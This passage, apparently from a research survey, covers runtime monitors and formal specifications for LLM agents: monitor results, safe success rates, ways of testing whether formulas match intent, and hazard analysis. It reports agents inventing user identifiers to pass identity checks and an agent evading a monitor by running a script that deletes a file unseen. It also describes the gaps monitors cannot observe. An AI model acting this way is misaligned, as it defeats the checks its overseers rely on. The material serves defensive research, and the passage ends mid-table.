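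Agent-C lets a call reach a tool only if the call passes the formulas, so its 100 per cent compliance follows from the proof if the code is correct. The result doesn't show that the formulas match the written policy. The completion figures are more informative, because a monitor could achieve perfect compliance by blocking everything. Agent-C raised completion for every model, probably because agents that would have finished by breaking a rule found a permitted way to finish. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C in one comparison, on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B.

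Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 hostile scenarios for each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29 per cent of the retail scenarios without Agent-C and in none with it. A harm rate of up to 16 per cent would still be compatible with seeing no harm in 17 scenarios, so the proof is the better reason to trust this result.

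The protection slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it. It took 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

### Why AgentSpec's results vary

According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec's developers reported that it prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household agents, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. In VIGIL's main test, AgentSpec caught only 47 per cent of violations.

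These results are compatible because they come from different tasks. Li and colleagues found that AgentSpec caught 93 per cent of violations on SafeAgentBench, where a single action usually shows the violation. It did badly on rules that depend on earlier events, where its score also depends on how much work goes into writing the Python predicates. In both comparisons, researchers presenting a rival system did that work. They may have done it well, but they had less reason to tune AgentSpec than their own tool.

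### Contracts compiled in advance

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that avoids calling a solver at each step by compiling each rule into an automaton, a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. For C1 and a single message, three states are enough: "not approved", "approved" and "violated". Approval changes the state from "not approved" to "approved". Sending the message without approval changes it to "violated", which is permanent, while sending it after approval leaves the state unchanged. To check a call, ContrAgent only has to look up the next state. For many messages, the monitor would also have to store which ones have approval, so that it could evaluate the predicate "this message has approval" at each call.

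Each rule in ContrAgent is a *contract* that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent. For C1, the assumption might be that the queue returns a valid approval record, and the guarantee might be that the agent sends only approved messages. If the queue returns a corrupted record, ContrAgent blocks the call but attributes the failure to the surroundings. This helps with Duhem's problem of deciding what to blame for a mismatch, if the corruption appears in the log.

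ContrAgent also distinguishes a permanent violation from an obligation that is still open. Under C3, an unanswered request leaves the contract "active" until the run ends, when the verdict becomes "fail". The same automaton can therefore check live calls and score old logs. Xiao and colleagues prove that live checking and log scoring agree for safety properties when the assumption holds. They can disagree for C3, because ContrAgent may block no calls during a run and still fail it at the end.

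Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks and describe it as "competitive" with language-model judges, classifiers and other guardrails, while each check takes orders of magnitude less time. The accuracy claims made for VIGIL and Agent-C are stronger. Xiao and colleagues also write that Agent-C relies on token-level control of the model, which is true of its main version but not of the version that re-prompts the model.

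### Safe success and the verifier tax

A monitor can block nearly every forbidden action and still leave the company with an assistant that gets almost nothing done. The *safe success rate* (SSR) takes both into account:

$$\mathrm{SSR}=\frac{\text{tasks completed correctly and without a violation}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Suppose the office assistant receives 100 tasks that each require an approved external email. In each task it tries ten times to send the email without approval, and the monitor catches 94 per cent of these attempts. If the catches are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is $0.94^{10}\approx0.54$, so about 46 tasks contain a violation. The tasks might end like this:

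| | Finished | Not finished |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 4 | 50 |
| At least one violation | 40 | 6 |

The assistant finishes 44 tasks, but the SSR is 4 per cent. A monitor that caught every attempt would prevent all the violations, but the SSR would stay low unless the assistant started asking for approval.

Sah and Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found a gap of this kind on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Using two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, they compared a basic tool-calling agent, one that also plans, and one whose actions pass through a policy check. The policy check intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but in most settings the SSR was below 5 per cent. Many tasks ended in unsafe success, mainly because the models invented user identifiers to get around the customer identity check.

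Agent-C's results on the same benchmark seem to contradict this because the headline figures measure different things. The 94 per cent is a share of forbidden actions, while Agent-C's 100 per cent is a share of tasks. The Agent-C figure to compare with Sah and Sah's SSR is the share of tasks that an agent finished within the policy, which was between 35 and 80 per cent.

The difference is still large, and model size doesn't explain it, since Qwen3-8B is smaller than either of Sah and Sah's models and reached 42 per cent on retail tasks and 39 per cent on airline tasks with Agent-C. The rules may explain more. One of Agent-C's rules lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email and the result matches the order's owner in the database, so an invented identifier fails. What happens after a block probably matters too, because Agent-C makes the model choose again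 immediately, and Sah and Sah conclude that agents need better reasoning after an intervention. Nobody has run both systems with the same models and rules, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

The meaning of "verifier tax" has also changed. Sah and Sah use it for the longer conversations and extra computation that enforcement causes. Dantas and colleagues use it for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks safely, and they summarise the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". An SSR below 5 per cent doesn't show a reduction without the SSR for an agent that has no monitor, because small models may rarely finish tasks safely anyway. In the Agent-C experiments, Qwen3-8B without any guardrail finished only 11 or 12 per cent of its tasks within the policy.

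Dantas and colleagues also describe agents that keep inventing identifiers while the monitor blocks each attempt, so the task never ends. Sah and Sah instead connect invented identifiers with tasks that the agents finished. In the first case, the company would need to give agents a better way to continue after a block. In the second, it would need to fix the rules that let an invented identifier through.

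A monitor can also warn before a violation is imminent. ProbGuard, another system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, uses past runs to estimate how likely each situation is to lead to a violation, and intervenes when the probability gets too high. It reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65 per cent, and the agents still completed 80 per cent of their tasks. None of the reviewed studies compared this approach with blocking on the same tasks.

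### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for their systematic review and included 38 studies. They graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine. In their version, each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four problems:

- weaknesses in the studies, such as unreleased code
- conflicting results
- test conditions unlike real use
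- too little data, such as a single study

Seven of the nine claims received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. These include the verifier tax, which rests on one study, and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100 per cent compliance in closed domains, which rests on the studies of Agent-C and AgentSpec.

The other two claims are rated "Moderate". The first is that none of the 16 agents tested on 2,000 cases in a broad safety benchmark scored above 60 per cent. The second is that language models usually produce grammatically valid temporal logic, though the formulas may still be wrong.

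Even these grades are too high by GRADE's own guidelines, which start observational studies at "Low". Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that standard to lower every rating by one level. But "Low" is two levels below "High" on their scale, so the ratings should drop by two levels, which would make all nine claims "Very Low".

The review has weaknesses of its own, most of which it reports. One person selected the studies and did not keep the individual screening records. In September 2026, three of the authors screened the results of a repeated search and agreed well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the new search returned only 13 of the 38 studies, and all three authors judged three of those outside the review's scope. They also found 11 relevant papers that the review had left out, ten of which were available before the original search.

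The review's data also contain at least one error. The review lists Agent-C's delay as "not quantified" and states that no included study reports the effect on total task time, but Kamath and colleagues report that effect. The missing papers could raise some grades if they repeat earlier results, but Dantas and colleagues know of no independent study that has reproduced the figures of 94 and 5 per cent.

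### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor can check only the events it receives. In one of the three violations that VIGIL missed, the agent was required to check an archive before deleting the original file. Instead, it ran a script called `secure_archive.py`, which created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. The log recorded only that the agent had run a script. Li and colleagues state that VIGIL's guarantee assumes a complete record of the agent's actions, and that VIGIL cannot observe what happens inside such a script.

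The office assistant could get around C1 in the same way if it can run code. A script could send customer data through an outside web service without calling `send_email`, unless the mail gateway is its only outbound connection.

Rules that compare runs are another gap, since a monitor normally has access to only one run. A monitor for C2 could create the second run itself by repeating each task with a different customer record, then compare the outgoing mail before releasing it. Xiao and colleagues mention a similar defence called MELON, which detects planted instructions by repeating an agent's run with the user's request hidden. Repeating each C2 task would roughly double the computation, and the second run must not have any real effects.

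Even with a complete log and correct formulas, an agent can cause harm through steps that are each permitted. Li and colleagues found an example in NVIDIA tool packages, where the instructions for submitting jobs to shared graphics processors set no limit on retries. When an evaluation failed, the agent submitted the job again and again. Each submission was allowed, and the harm was the total cost, which NVIDIA acknowledged as a real concern. Similarly, the office assistant could send a customer an approved payment reminder every day for a month without breaking C1. A monitor can count reminders, and ContrAgent has counters for this, but a monitor enforces a limit only if somebody has written one.

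## Testing whether a formula says what was meant

A monitor that enforces a constraint perfectly is of little use if somebody wrote the constraint down wrongly. Suppose an engineer turns C1 into "no external email until an approval has occurred":

$$\neg\mathit{send}\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{approve}$$

Here $\mathit{send}$ means that the agent sends any external email, $\mathit{approve}$ means that an approver accepts any message, and $\mathsf{W}$ is "weak until". The sentence sounds close to C1, but like the first attempt to write C1 in LTL, it lets the agent send anything after one approval. Before that approval, it also forbids external emails that contain no customer data. A gateway could provably satisfy this formula and still let the whole customer database leave the company by email. Dantas and colleagues call this kind of clean verdict "false assurance".

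Engineers have several tests for catching such mistakes before anyone relies on a formula. Some of them find nothing wrong with this one.

### Can the rules be kept, and can they be broken?

To test *consistency*, an engineer gives a solver all the constraints and asks for one run that satisfies them all. The faulty rule passes this test because the approver can accept an invoice email and the agent can then send it. The test is bad at catching rules that are too weak, because weakening a rule can only add to the runs that satisfy it.

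A stricter test, *realisability*, checks whether some system could keep the rules whatever the people around it do. Suppose the company adds a rule that every invoice containing customer data must go out within an hour. This is consistent with C1, because the approver might answer in time, but the two rules aren't realisable together, because the approver might be at lunch and the agent then couldn't satisfy both. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed how to decide realisability for LTL in 1989. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes a tool called FRET that supports the check for requirements in a restricted form of English. The earlier faulty rule passes this test too, since an agent can always wait for the first approval.

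*Non-vacuity* requires that some run can break the rule and that the rule's condition can arise. Suppose the gateway labels messages `customer_data` but the formula looks for `customer-data`. The predicate $\mathit{cust}$ is then false for every message, and C1 holds whatever the agent sends. An engineer can find such problems by replacing part of the formula with "false" and checking the system again. If the system still satisfies C1 with "an approver approved $m$" replaced by "false", the original result did not depend on approvals. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa automated a test of this kind in 1997. They reported that about a fifth of formulas held vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that the cause was always a real problem.

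The faulty rule passes both parts, because a run that opens with an external email breaks it. But it fails if the engineer also checks whether it can still be broken at each stage of an ordinary day. Once the approver has accepted anything, nothing that happens later can break the faulty rule, so its monitor may have nothing left to check from early in the day. C1 can still be broken at any stage, because the agent could always send a new message without approval.

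Passing the standard automatic checks is weak evidence that a formula is right. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into LTL. The system's outputs were grammatical, satisfiable and non-trivial in 86.2 per cent of cases, but equivalent to the intended formula in only 27.8 per cent. At least two in three of the formulas that passed the checks were therefore wrong.

### Example runs and deliberate faults

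Another method, adapted from ordinary software testing, is to write down some short runs, have the privacy officer label each one "allow" or "forbid", and compare the labels with the formula's verdicts. In this table, A and B are external emails that contain customer data, and C1 treats an edited message as a new one.

| Run | Privacy officer | Faulty rule | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve A, send A | Allow | Allows | Allows |
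| Send A without any approval | Forbid | Forbids | Forbids |
| Approve A, send A, send B | Forbid | Allows | Forbids |
| Approve A, edit it, send the edited version | Forbid | Allows | Forbids |
| Send a price list with no customer data and no approval | Allow | Forbids | Allows |

Most people would think of the first two runs, and the faulty rule gives the correct result for both. The other three runs reveal the fault, but only if someone thinks to test them.

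*Mutation* is a more systematic way to find revealing cases. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward popularised it in 1978 for grading the tests of ordinary programs. If a deliberately broken program passes all its tests, a test is probably missing. Similarly, if a formula holds for a deliberately broken gateway, the formula is probably missing a condition.

If an engineer removes the gateway's approval check altogether, the gateway violates the faulty rule as soon as the agent sends an external email before the first approval. If the engineer instead makes the gateway hold all external mail until the first approval of the day and then release everything, the broken gateway satisfies the faulty rule in every run. This second test shows the engineer that the rule is wrong.

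An unchanged verdict doesn't always mean there is a mistake. If the engineer changes only the wording of the gateway's error messages, C1 should still hold. For each altered system that still passes, someone has to decide whether the change would matter to the company.

The engineer can also alter the formula, for example by changing "an approval" to "an approval of this message", and check both versions against last month's log. If only the stricter version fails, the log contains an email that was sent without its own approval, and the privacy officer should read that email. If both versions hold, the engineer can't tell from the log which one the company meant, but can tell that nobody needed the looser version that month.

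### Two formulas from one sentence

Two engineers can also formalise the same sentence separately and have a solver search for a run on which their formulas disagree:

$$(\varphi_1\wedge\neg\varphi_2)\vee(\neg\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)$$

If one engineer wrote the faulty rule and the other wrote C1, the shortest disagreement is a single event in which the agent sends the price list without approval. Once the first engineer has limited the rule to customer data, the solver finds a two-event disagreement in which the approver accepts A and the agent sends B. The general problem is undecidable for formulas that, like C1, contain variables, but a search limited to, say, three messages and ten events always finishes.

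The idea resembles *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and a computer compares the outputs. Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed it in 1977. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it with 27 separately written programs and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Formulas can have the same problem. If the second engineer writes $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{send}\rightarrow\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve})$, the solver finds no disagreement, because this formula is logically equivalent to the faulty rule. Two attempts by the same language model are probably even less independent than attempts by two engineers.

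When the formulas disagree, the company has to ask whoever owns the requirement. Such reviews are old, and Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal procedure for inspecting designs and code in 1976. The form of the question matters a lot. A privacy officer may well say yes if the engineer asks, "So no external email goes out until there's been an approval?", but will say no if asked whether the agent may send B after the approver has accepted only A.

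Sometimes the officer has no answer ready. For example, the formulas might give different results for edited drafts, which perhaps nobody at the company has considered. Whatever the officer then decides becomes the requirement.

### Where the 24.8 per cent figure comes from

Few companies employ anyone who can write temporal logic, so it would help if language models could do it. Dantas and colleagues call specification "the bottleneck", citing a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations were semantically correct.

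Both numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which had models translate English descriptions into PDDL, a language for giving a planning program a starting situation and a goal. The lower number is for GPT-4o without worked examples. Of its outputs, 96.1 per cent were grammatical and 94.4 per cent described a problem that has a solution, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. The higher number is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after extra training on the benchmark's own training data. The range therefore covers only one general model and the best of the specially trained ones.

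Zuo and colleagues judged whether a translation was right by turning it and the reference answer into graphs of objects and facts. They then added any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tested whether the objects in the two graphs could be paired so that all the facts agreed. This is much better than comparing text, because the same goal can be written in many ways.

It's less clear what the result implies for safety constraints. The benchmark covers three toy domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles, and its descriptions contain no rules about the order of events. A significant portion of the errors occurred because the models added object types that the supplied domain didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the check ignored these extra types. The models also date from 2024. The figures are therefore poor evidence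 of how often a current model would get C1 wrong.

The gap between grammar and meaning isn't peculiar to planning languages, though. *NeuroNL2LTL* reports a similar gap for LTL, again with older general models for comparison:

| System | Target language | Grammatical | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | PDDL | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | LTL | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | LTL | 79.8% | 15.4% |
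| NeuroNL2LTL | LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |

Newcomb and Ochoa tested newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They took 15 requirements from seven software documents, collected five formulas per requirement from each of six models, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models can achieve "practically significant performance" without special training. Their result is more encouraging than the older ones, but 15 requirements is a small sample.

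One of their measures, pass@$k$, is easy to misread. It gives the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If two of a model's five formulas are right, the chance is 0.4 for a single attempt, but for three attempts it is

$$1-\binom{3}{3}\Big/\binom{5}{3}=0.9.$$

A company benefits from the 0.9 only if it can tell which of the three formulas is right. Newcomb and Ochoa also measured how often a model repeats the same formula. This is useful, but a model that wrote the faulty rule five times would get a perfect score.

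Some of the apparent errors may come from ambiguity in the English. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that one requirement can have several plausible formulas that aren't equivalent, and that an earlier evaluation of the tool nl2spec accepted only the expert's reading. A sensible translation can therefore count as wrong.

The most direct evidence for agents comes from Agent-C, where Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn plain-English policies into rules in Agent-C's language. The generated rules differed from the hand-written ones, mostly by adding checks that the rules for other tools already covered. On the ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B had identical compliance and task-completion scores with both sets of rules.

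This shows that the extra checks didn't measurably harm the agent's work. It is weaker evidence that the generated rules match the policy, because the comparison didn't include the hostile scenarios, where an overly lenient rule would be most likely to matter.

### Systems that ask before they translate

Some newer systems look for unclear wording and ask the user about it. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for signal temporal logic. It first looks for missing information, as when a rule requires a signal to "decrease" without specifying by how much, and then for wording with more than one reading. To phrase a question about such wording, it generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares the results with the original sentence. This automates part of the comparison between two engineers' formulas. For C1, a good question would be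 whether one approval also covers later messages.

On two benchmarks, ClarifySTL's formulas agreed with the reference formulas on 82.7 and 84.9 per cent of sampled traces, compared with 70.3 and 73.6 per cent for the best earlier system. These percentages don't show how many formulas were correct, because a wrong formula can still agree with the reference on some traces. For example, the faulty rule would agree with C1 on the log of any day when every external email had its own approval.

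Ten researchers and graduate students, all with at least three years' experience of signal temporal logic, answered ClarifySTL's questions. For requirements that had been unclear, between 91.5 and 98.4 per cent of the resulting formulas were correct, depending on the benchmark and the kind of defect. But when two participants clarified the same requirement, their answers produced matching formulas only 87.2 per cent of the time. A privacy officer with no training in logic might do worse, although they would know what the company wants.

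Asking about unclear wording doesn't always improve a translation. Fang and colleagues also instructed five general models to find unclear wording and ask about it, without ClarifySTL's specially trained detectors. On one of the two benchmarks, all five models agreed with the reference on fewer traces when they asked questions than when they translated directly. The figures therefore support the paper's conclusion that interaction improves translation only on the other benchmark. One reason may be that these models are bad at detecting ambiguity. On a test set built for the purpose, Claude 4 Sonnet classified 54.4 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with 72 per cent for three computer science students and 93.1 per cent for the trained detector.

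Even a good answer can get lost afterwards. In ClarifySTL's main example, if a signal $x_1$ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, another signal $x_2$ must decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

$$\mathsf{F}_{[10,150]}(x_1>0.2)\rightarrow\mathsf{G}_{[0,30]}(x_2<0.5).$$

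By the usual definitions, $\mathsf{G}_{[0,30]}$ here covers the first 30 seconds of the run. If $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula checks seconds 0 to 30, but the user meant seconds 100 to 130. The user also wanted $x_2$ to decrease by 0.5, but the formula requires it to stay below 0.5.

Mistakes about when an interval starts seem to be common. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a small test in which ChatGPT had to list every reading of five ambiguous sentences. Of the 14 formulas it returned, 11 matched a reading the researchers had identified. The main failure was starting an interval at the wrong time. For one sentence, ChatGPT found neither of the two readings.

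Users can catch some of these mistakes if they see which words match which parts of the formula. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, nl2spec lists which fragment of the requirement became which part of the formula, and users can correct one entry without rewriting the rest. The list might expose the faulty rule, because the words "that message" in C1 would have no matching part in the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa also discuss a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. For the faulty rule, the timeline would show a period without sending, then one approval, then no restriction.

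### Intent formalization

Lahiri (2026), of Microsoft Research, treats all this as one research problem in *Intent Formalization*. Lahiri uses the title phrase to mean automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check. The main concern is AI-written code, which people increasingly accept without reading. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. The generated code will implement one of these readings, and it will look fine in either case.

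Specifications can be partial or complete. Single tests, such as the expected output for a given list, take the least effort. Next come conditions that a program checks every time the code runs, and then logical contracts that a verifier can prove for all inputs. The most complete specifications are written in special-purpose languages and have enough detail to generate the code. Lahiri thinks people should start with tests where a request is most ambiguous, and write fuller specifications only where they need more reliability.

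Only the user can determine whether a specification is right, which is a difficulty for Lahiri as it is for the company. The paper therefore proposes two measures that use tests in place of the user. A specification is *sound* for a set of tests if it accepts every correct pair of input and output, and *complete* to the extent that it rejects those pairs when the correct output is replaced with a wrong one. Logicians use both words differently. Neither measure requires the program to have been written.

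The same measures work for runs of the office assistant. The faulty rule isn't sound for the runs in the earlier table, because it rejects the harmless price list. To measure completeness, take the correct run "approve A, send A" and spoil it in four ways:

- delete the approval
- move the approval after the email
- edit A between the approval and the email
- add a second customer-data email, B, without approval

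The faulty rule rejects the first two runs and accepts the others, so its completeness is 50 per cent, while C1 rejects all four. But if the tester had only deleted or moved approvals, the faulty rule would have scored 100 per cent. Lahiri acknowledges that the score depends on which spoiled outputs are tested, and says they should reflect mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make. For soundness, the main challenge is collecting enough correct examples, since a specification can accept a handful and still reject something harmless.

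Within those limits, the measures can detect mistakes that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The automated measure detected this flaw, and the corrected specification requires an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. Across the evaluation, the measures identified three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

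Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a system that applies the same idea to questions. It generates several candidate programs from a request, finds inputs on which they produce different outputs, and asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined", and each "yes" or "no" can eliminate candidates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and Lahiri helped develop the system, but the result supports asking people about concrete cases. If each question about the office assistant eliminated half of the remaining formulas, five questions would be enough to choose among 20, though they would not help if all 20 were wrong in the same way.

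### Why a person makes the final check

A program can compare a formula with labelled runs, a second formula or an English sentence. These also come from people or from a model that imitates people, and any of them can be wrong. If C1 and a labelled run disagree, the program can't determine whether the formula or the label needs correcting. Someone who knows what the company is trying to prevent has to decide, and may need to consult others. A sales manager and a privacy officer could reasonably disagree about whether a regular customer's accountant needs a fresh approval every month.

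Ammann argues that as automated proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those with particular care. The British Safeguarded AI programme therefore funds research on how people and AI systems can work on specifications together. It aims to develop tools for *elicitation*, which would help people state requirements that they hold only tacitly or that are spread across several people, and tools for *auditing*, which would show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A separate strand looks for fair ways for the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its plan doesn't report results for these goals.

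For the faulty rule, such a tool would need to show the privacy officer only one run, in which the approver accepts A and the agent sends B. The tool's value depends on which runs it shows. If the same language model writes the formula and picks the examples, it may omit the same case from both, and the officer will approve the faulty rule after judging every example sensibly. The company can reduce this risk by taking some examples from another source, such as mutated gateways, real logs or a colleague who has never seen the formula. Even then, the officer is judging rules that somebody wrote, and may never think of a threat that none of them covers.

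## Why one specification does not cover every threat

The office assistant's five constraints cover leaks, unanswered requests and harm to customers, but they allow the agent to promise a customer an unauthorised discount or insult a supplier. Two more rules would forbid both, but nobody knows how many other omissions remain.

### The ladder of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it. The last two columns of this table apply their descriptions to the office and to current work.

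| Level | Specification | Example from the office | Current work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent does whatever its training produced | Any system without stated limits |
| 1 | People judge the system by their intuitions and preferences | Staff rate a sample of emails | Common in training and testing |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A language model applies the privacy policy | Developers' published model specifications and constitutions |
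| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Hold external mail once the agent has opened a record | Hand-written rules in AgentSpec and Agent-C |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks for some predicates | C1 with a learned classifier for "customer data" | Feasible for single rules |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts 200 rules and the privacy officer checks each one | Early experiments with AI-written rules |
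| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | C5, with "worse off" covering money, health and reputation | None for a general-purpose assistant |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The office needs no rules of its own | None |

Most formal rules for language-model agents are at levels 3 and 4, while the documents that govern general-purpose models are at level 2. The ladder ranks specifications by safety, not by how many subjects they cover, so moving from level 2 to level 3 usually means dropping most of the subjects the document covered.

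### What broad documents leave to a judge

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, shows how broad a level 2 document can be. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) splits it into 405 rules on 45 topics. By comparison, Agent-C's rules for τ-bench cover customer service for one shop and one airline. But somebody has to judge whether a response obeys the Model Spec, and judges disagree.

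Zhang, Sleight and colleagues measured this disagreement in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially for over 70,000 of about 300,000 requests. Every request forces a trade-off, so this doesn't show how often models diverge in ordinary use.

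Three language models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Any two judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and the agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five broke the Model Spec 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote of the judges. If one judge's objection was enough, the figure for the same answers was 49.4 per cent.

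Newer judges still have this problem. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) present a method for scoring a model against any rulebook and try it on 11 documents, including the Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, financial regulations and AI laws. When two other judges rescored the same answers, one model's score varied by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so the scores are useful for choosing between models, but they only weakly support a claim such as "this model meets 90 per cent of its obligations".

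Many written rules also don't apply to individual responses. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to *design* their systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, and no single reply can fulfil that duty. Of the 1,003 obligations that Rhodes and Singer extracted, an assistant could obey or break only 489 in a single response or tool call. The share was 68 per cent for developers' documents and 25 per cent for financial conduct rules. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 of the 489 because testing them would have meant asking for content that the models' providers prohibit. The researchers expect models to obey those rules unusually well, but the omission means that the test provides little evidence about how models handle some of the most dangerous requests.

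Xie and colleagues argue that translating a document like the Model Spec into logic to get clear verdicts loses the differences between "may", "should" and "must", along with defaults, exceptions and soft obligations. Suppose the office policy says that the agent should normally reply to a customer within a day. A formula with a one-day deadline would count every late reply as a violation, even one with a good excuse. If the author adds "unless there is a good reason", somebody has to judge what counts as a good reason, so the formula again contains a predicate that depends on a judge.

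### Threats nobody listed

Whether a specification is in English or in logic, its writers can only include rules against threats they have thought of. Safety engineers look for other threats by *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for circumstances in which a system could cause harm. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on long experience with critical systems to explain why this search matters more than proof. According to the paper, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements; the failures were in the requirements themselves. One example is the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flight software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The engineers had not dealt with that hazard, so proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

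Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. They find only three of these in the guaranteed safe AI proposal: the world model, the safety requirements and verification. The missing steps include hazard analysis, the check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and the overall argument that the system is safe enough to use, which they consider the most important and failure-prone. They acknowledge that the proposal may include some of these implicitly.

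One widely used method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and asks four questions about every control action. For the agent's action "send email", the questions might turn up these hazards:

| Question | Hazard | Do C1 to C5 cover it? |
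|---|---|---|
| Could the action cause harm? | Customer data leaves without approval | Yes, C1 |
| Could its absence cause harm? | The agent never passes on a customer's cancellation, and she pays for another year | No, because she would also have paid if the agent had done nothing |
| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | A customer learns of a price rise after the deadline for objecting | No, because without the agent he would not have learned of it at all |
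| Could it stop too soon or go on too long? | Reminders continue after the customer has paid | Perhaps C5, if annoyance makes a customer worse off |

Asking four routine questions about a single action has revealed at least two threats that the specification does not cover. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes applying this kind of analysis to agents that use tools, and turning the results into rules about which data may pass from one tool to another.

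The method can miss hazards because it covers only actions that appear in the diagram. If the analyst forgets that the agent can create calendar invitations, the analysis will miss a leak through the calendar. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI tools that now help people carry out such analyses, and finds hazards that are missed when the analysis covers only the target system. For example, the tool might make an unlogged call to a language model, or somebody might tamper with the system's description to steer the analysis.

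To estimate how many hazards it has missed, the company can apply a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first team has found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80 per cent. If it has also found 80 per cent of all hazards, there are about $40/0.8=50$ in total. Together, the two lists contain 46 different hazards, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of hazard, which is likely if they have the same training or use the same language model.

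General-purpose models make hazard analysis harder because their developers don't know where people will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds an application must do most of the analysis. They also think governments have concentrated too narrowly on malicious users of very powerful systems. They worry that systems that are only fairly good could take people's jobs, do the work worse and fill the world with mediocre information, without anybody intending harm.

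The AI Risk Repository, which MIT researchers first released in 2024, sorted 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The office's constraints mostly concern one subdomain, privacy. Others include false information, cyberattacks, overreliance on AI, concentration of power and environmental damage. Some risks in the repository can't be a violation by any single system. For example, unemployment may rise because thousands of companies each deploy a harmless assistant, and no assistant's log would contain a run that was at fault.

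### Subjects with different basic terms

Even for threats that everyone has listed, a rule about one is often no help in writing a rule about another, because they concern different kinds of thing:

| Threat | What a rule has to refer to | A rule somebody could write now | What it misses |
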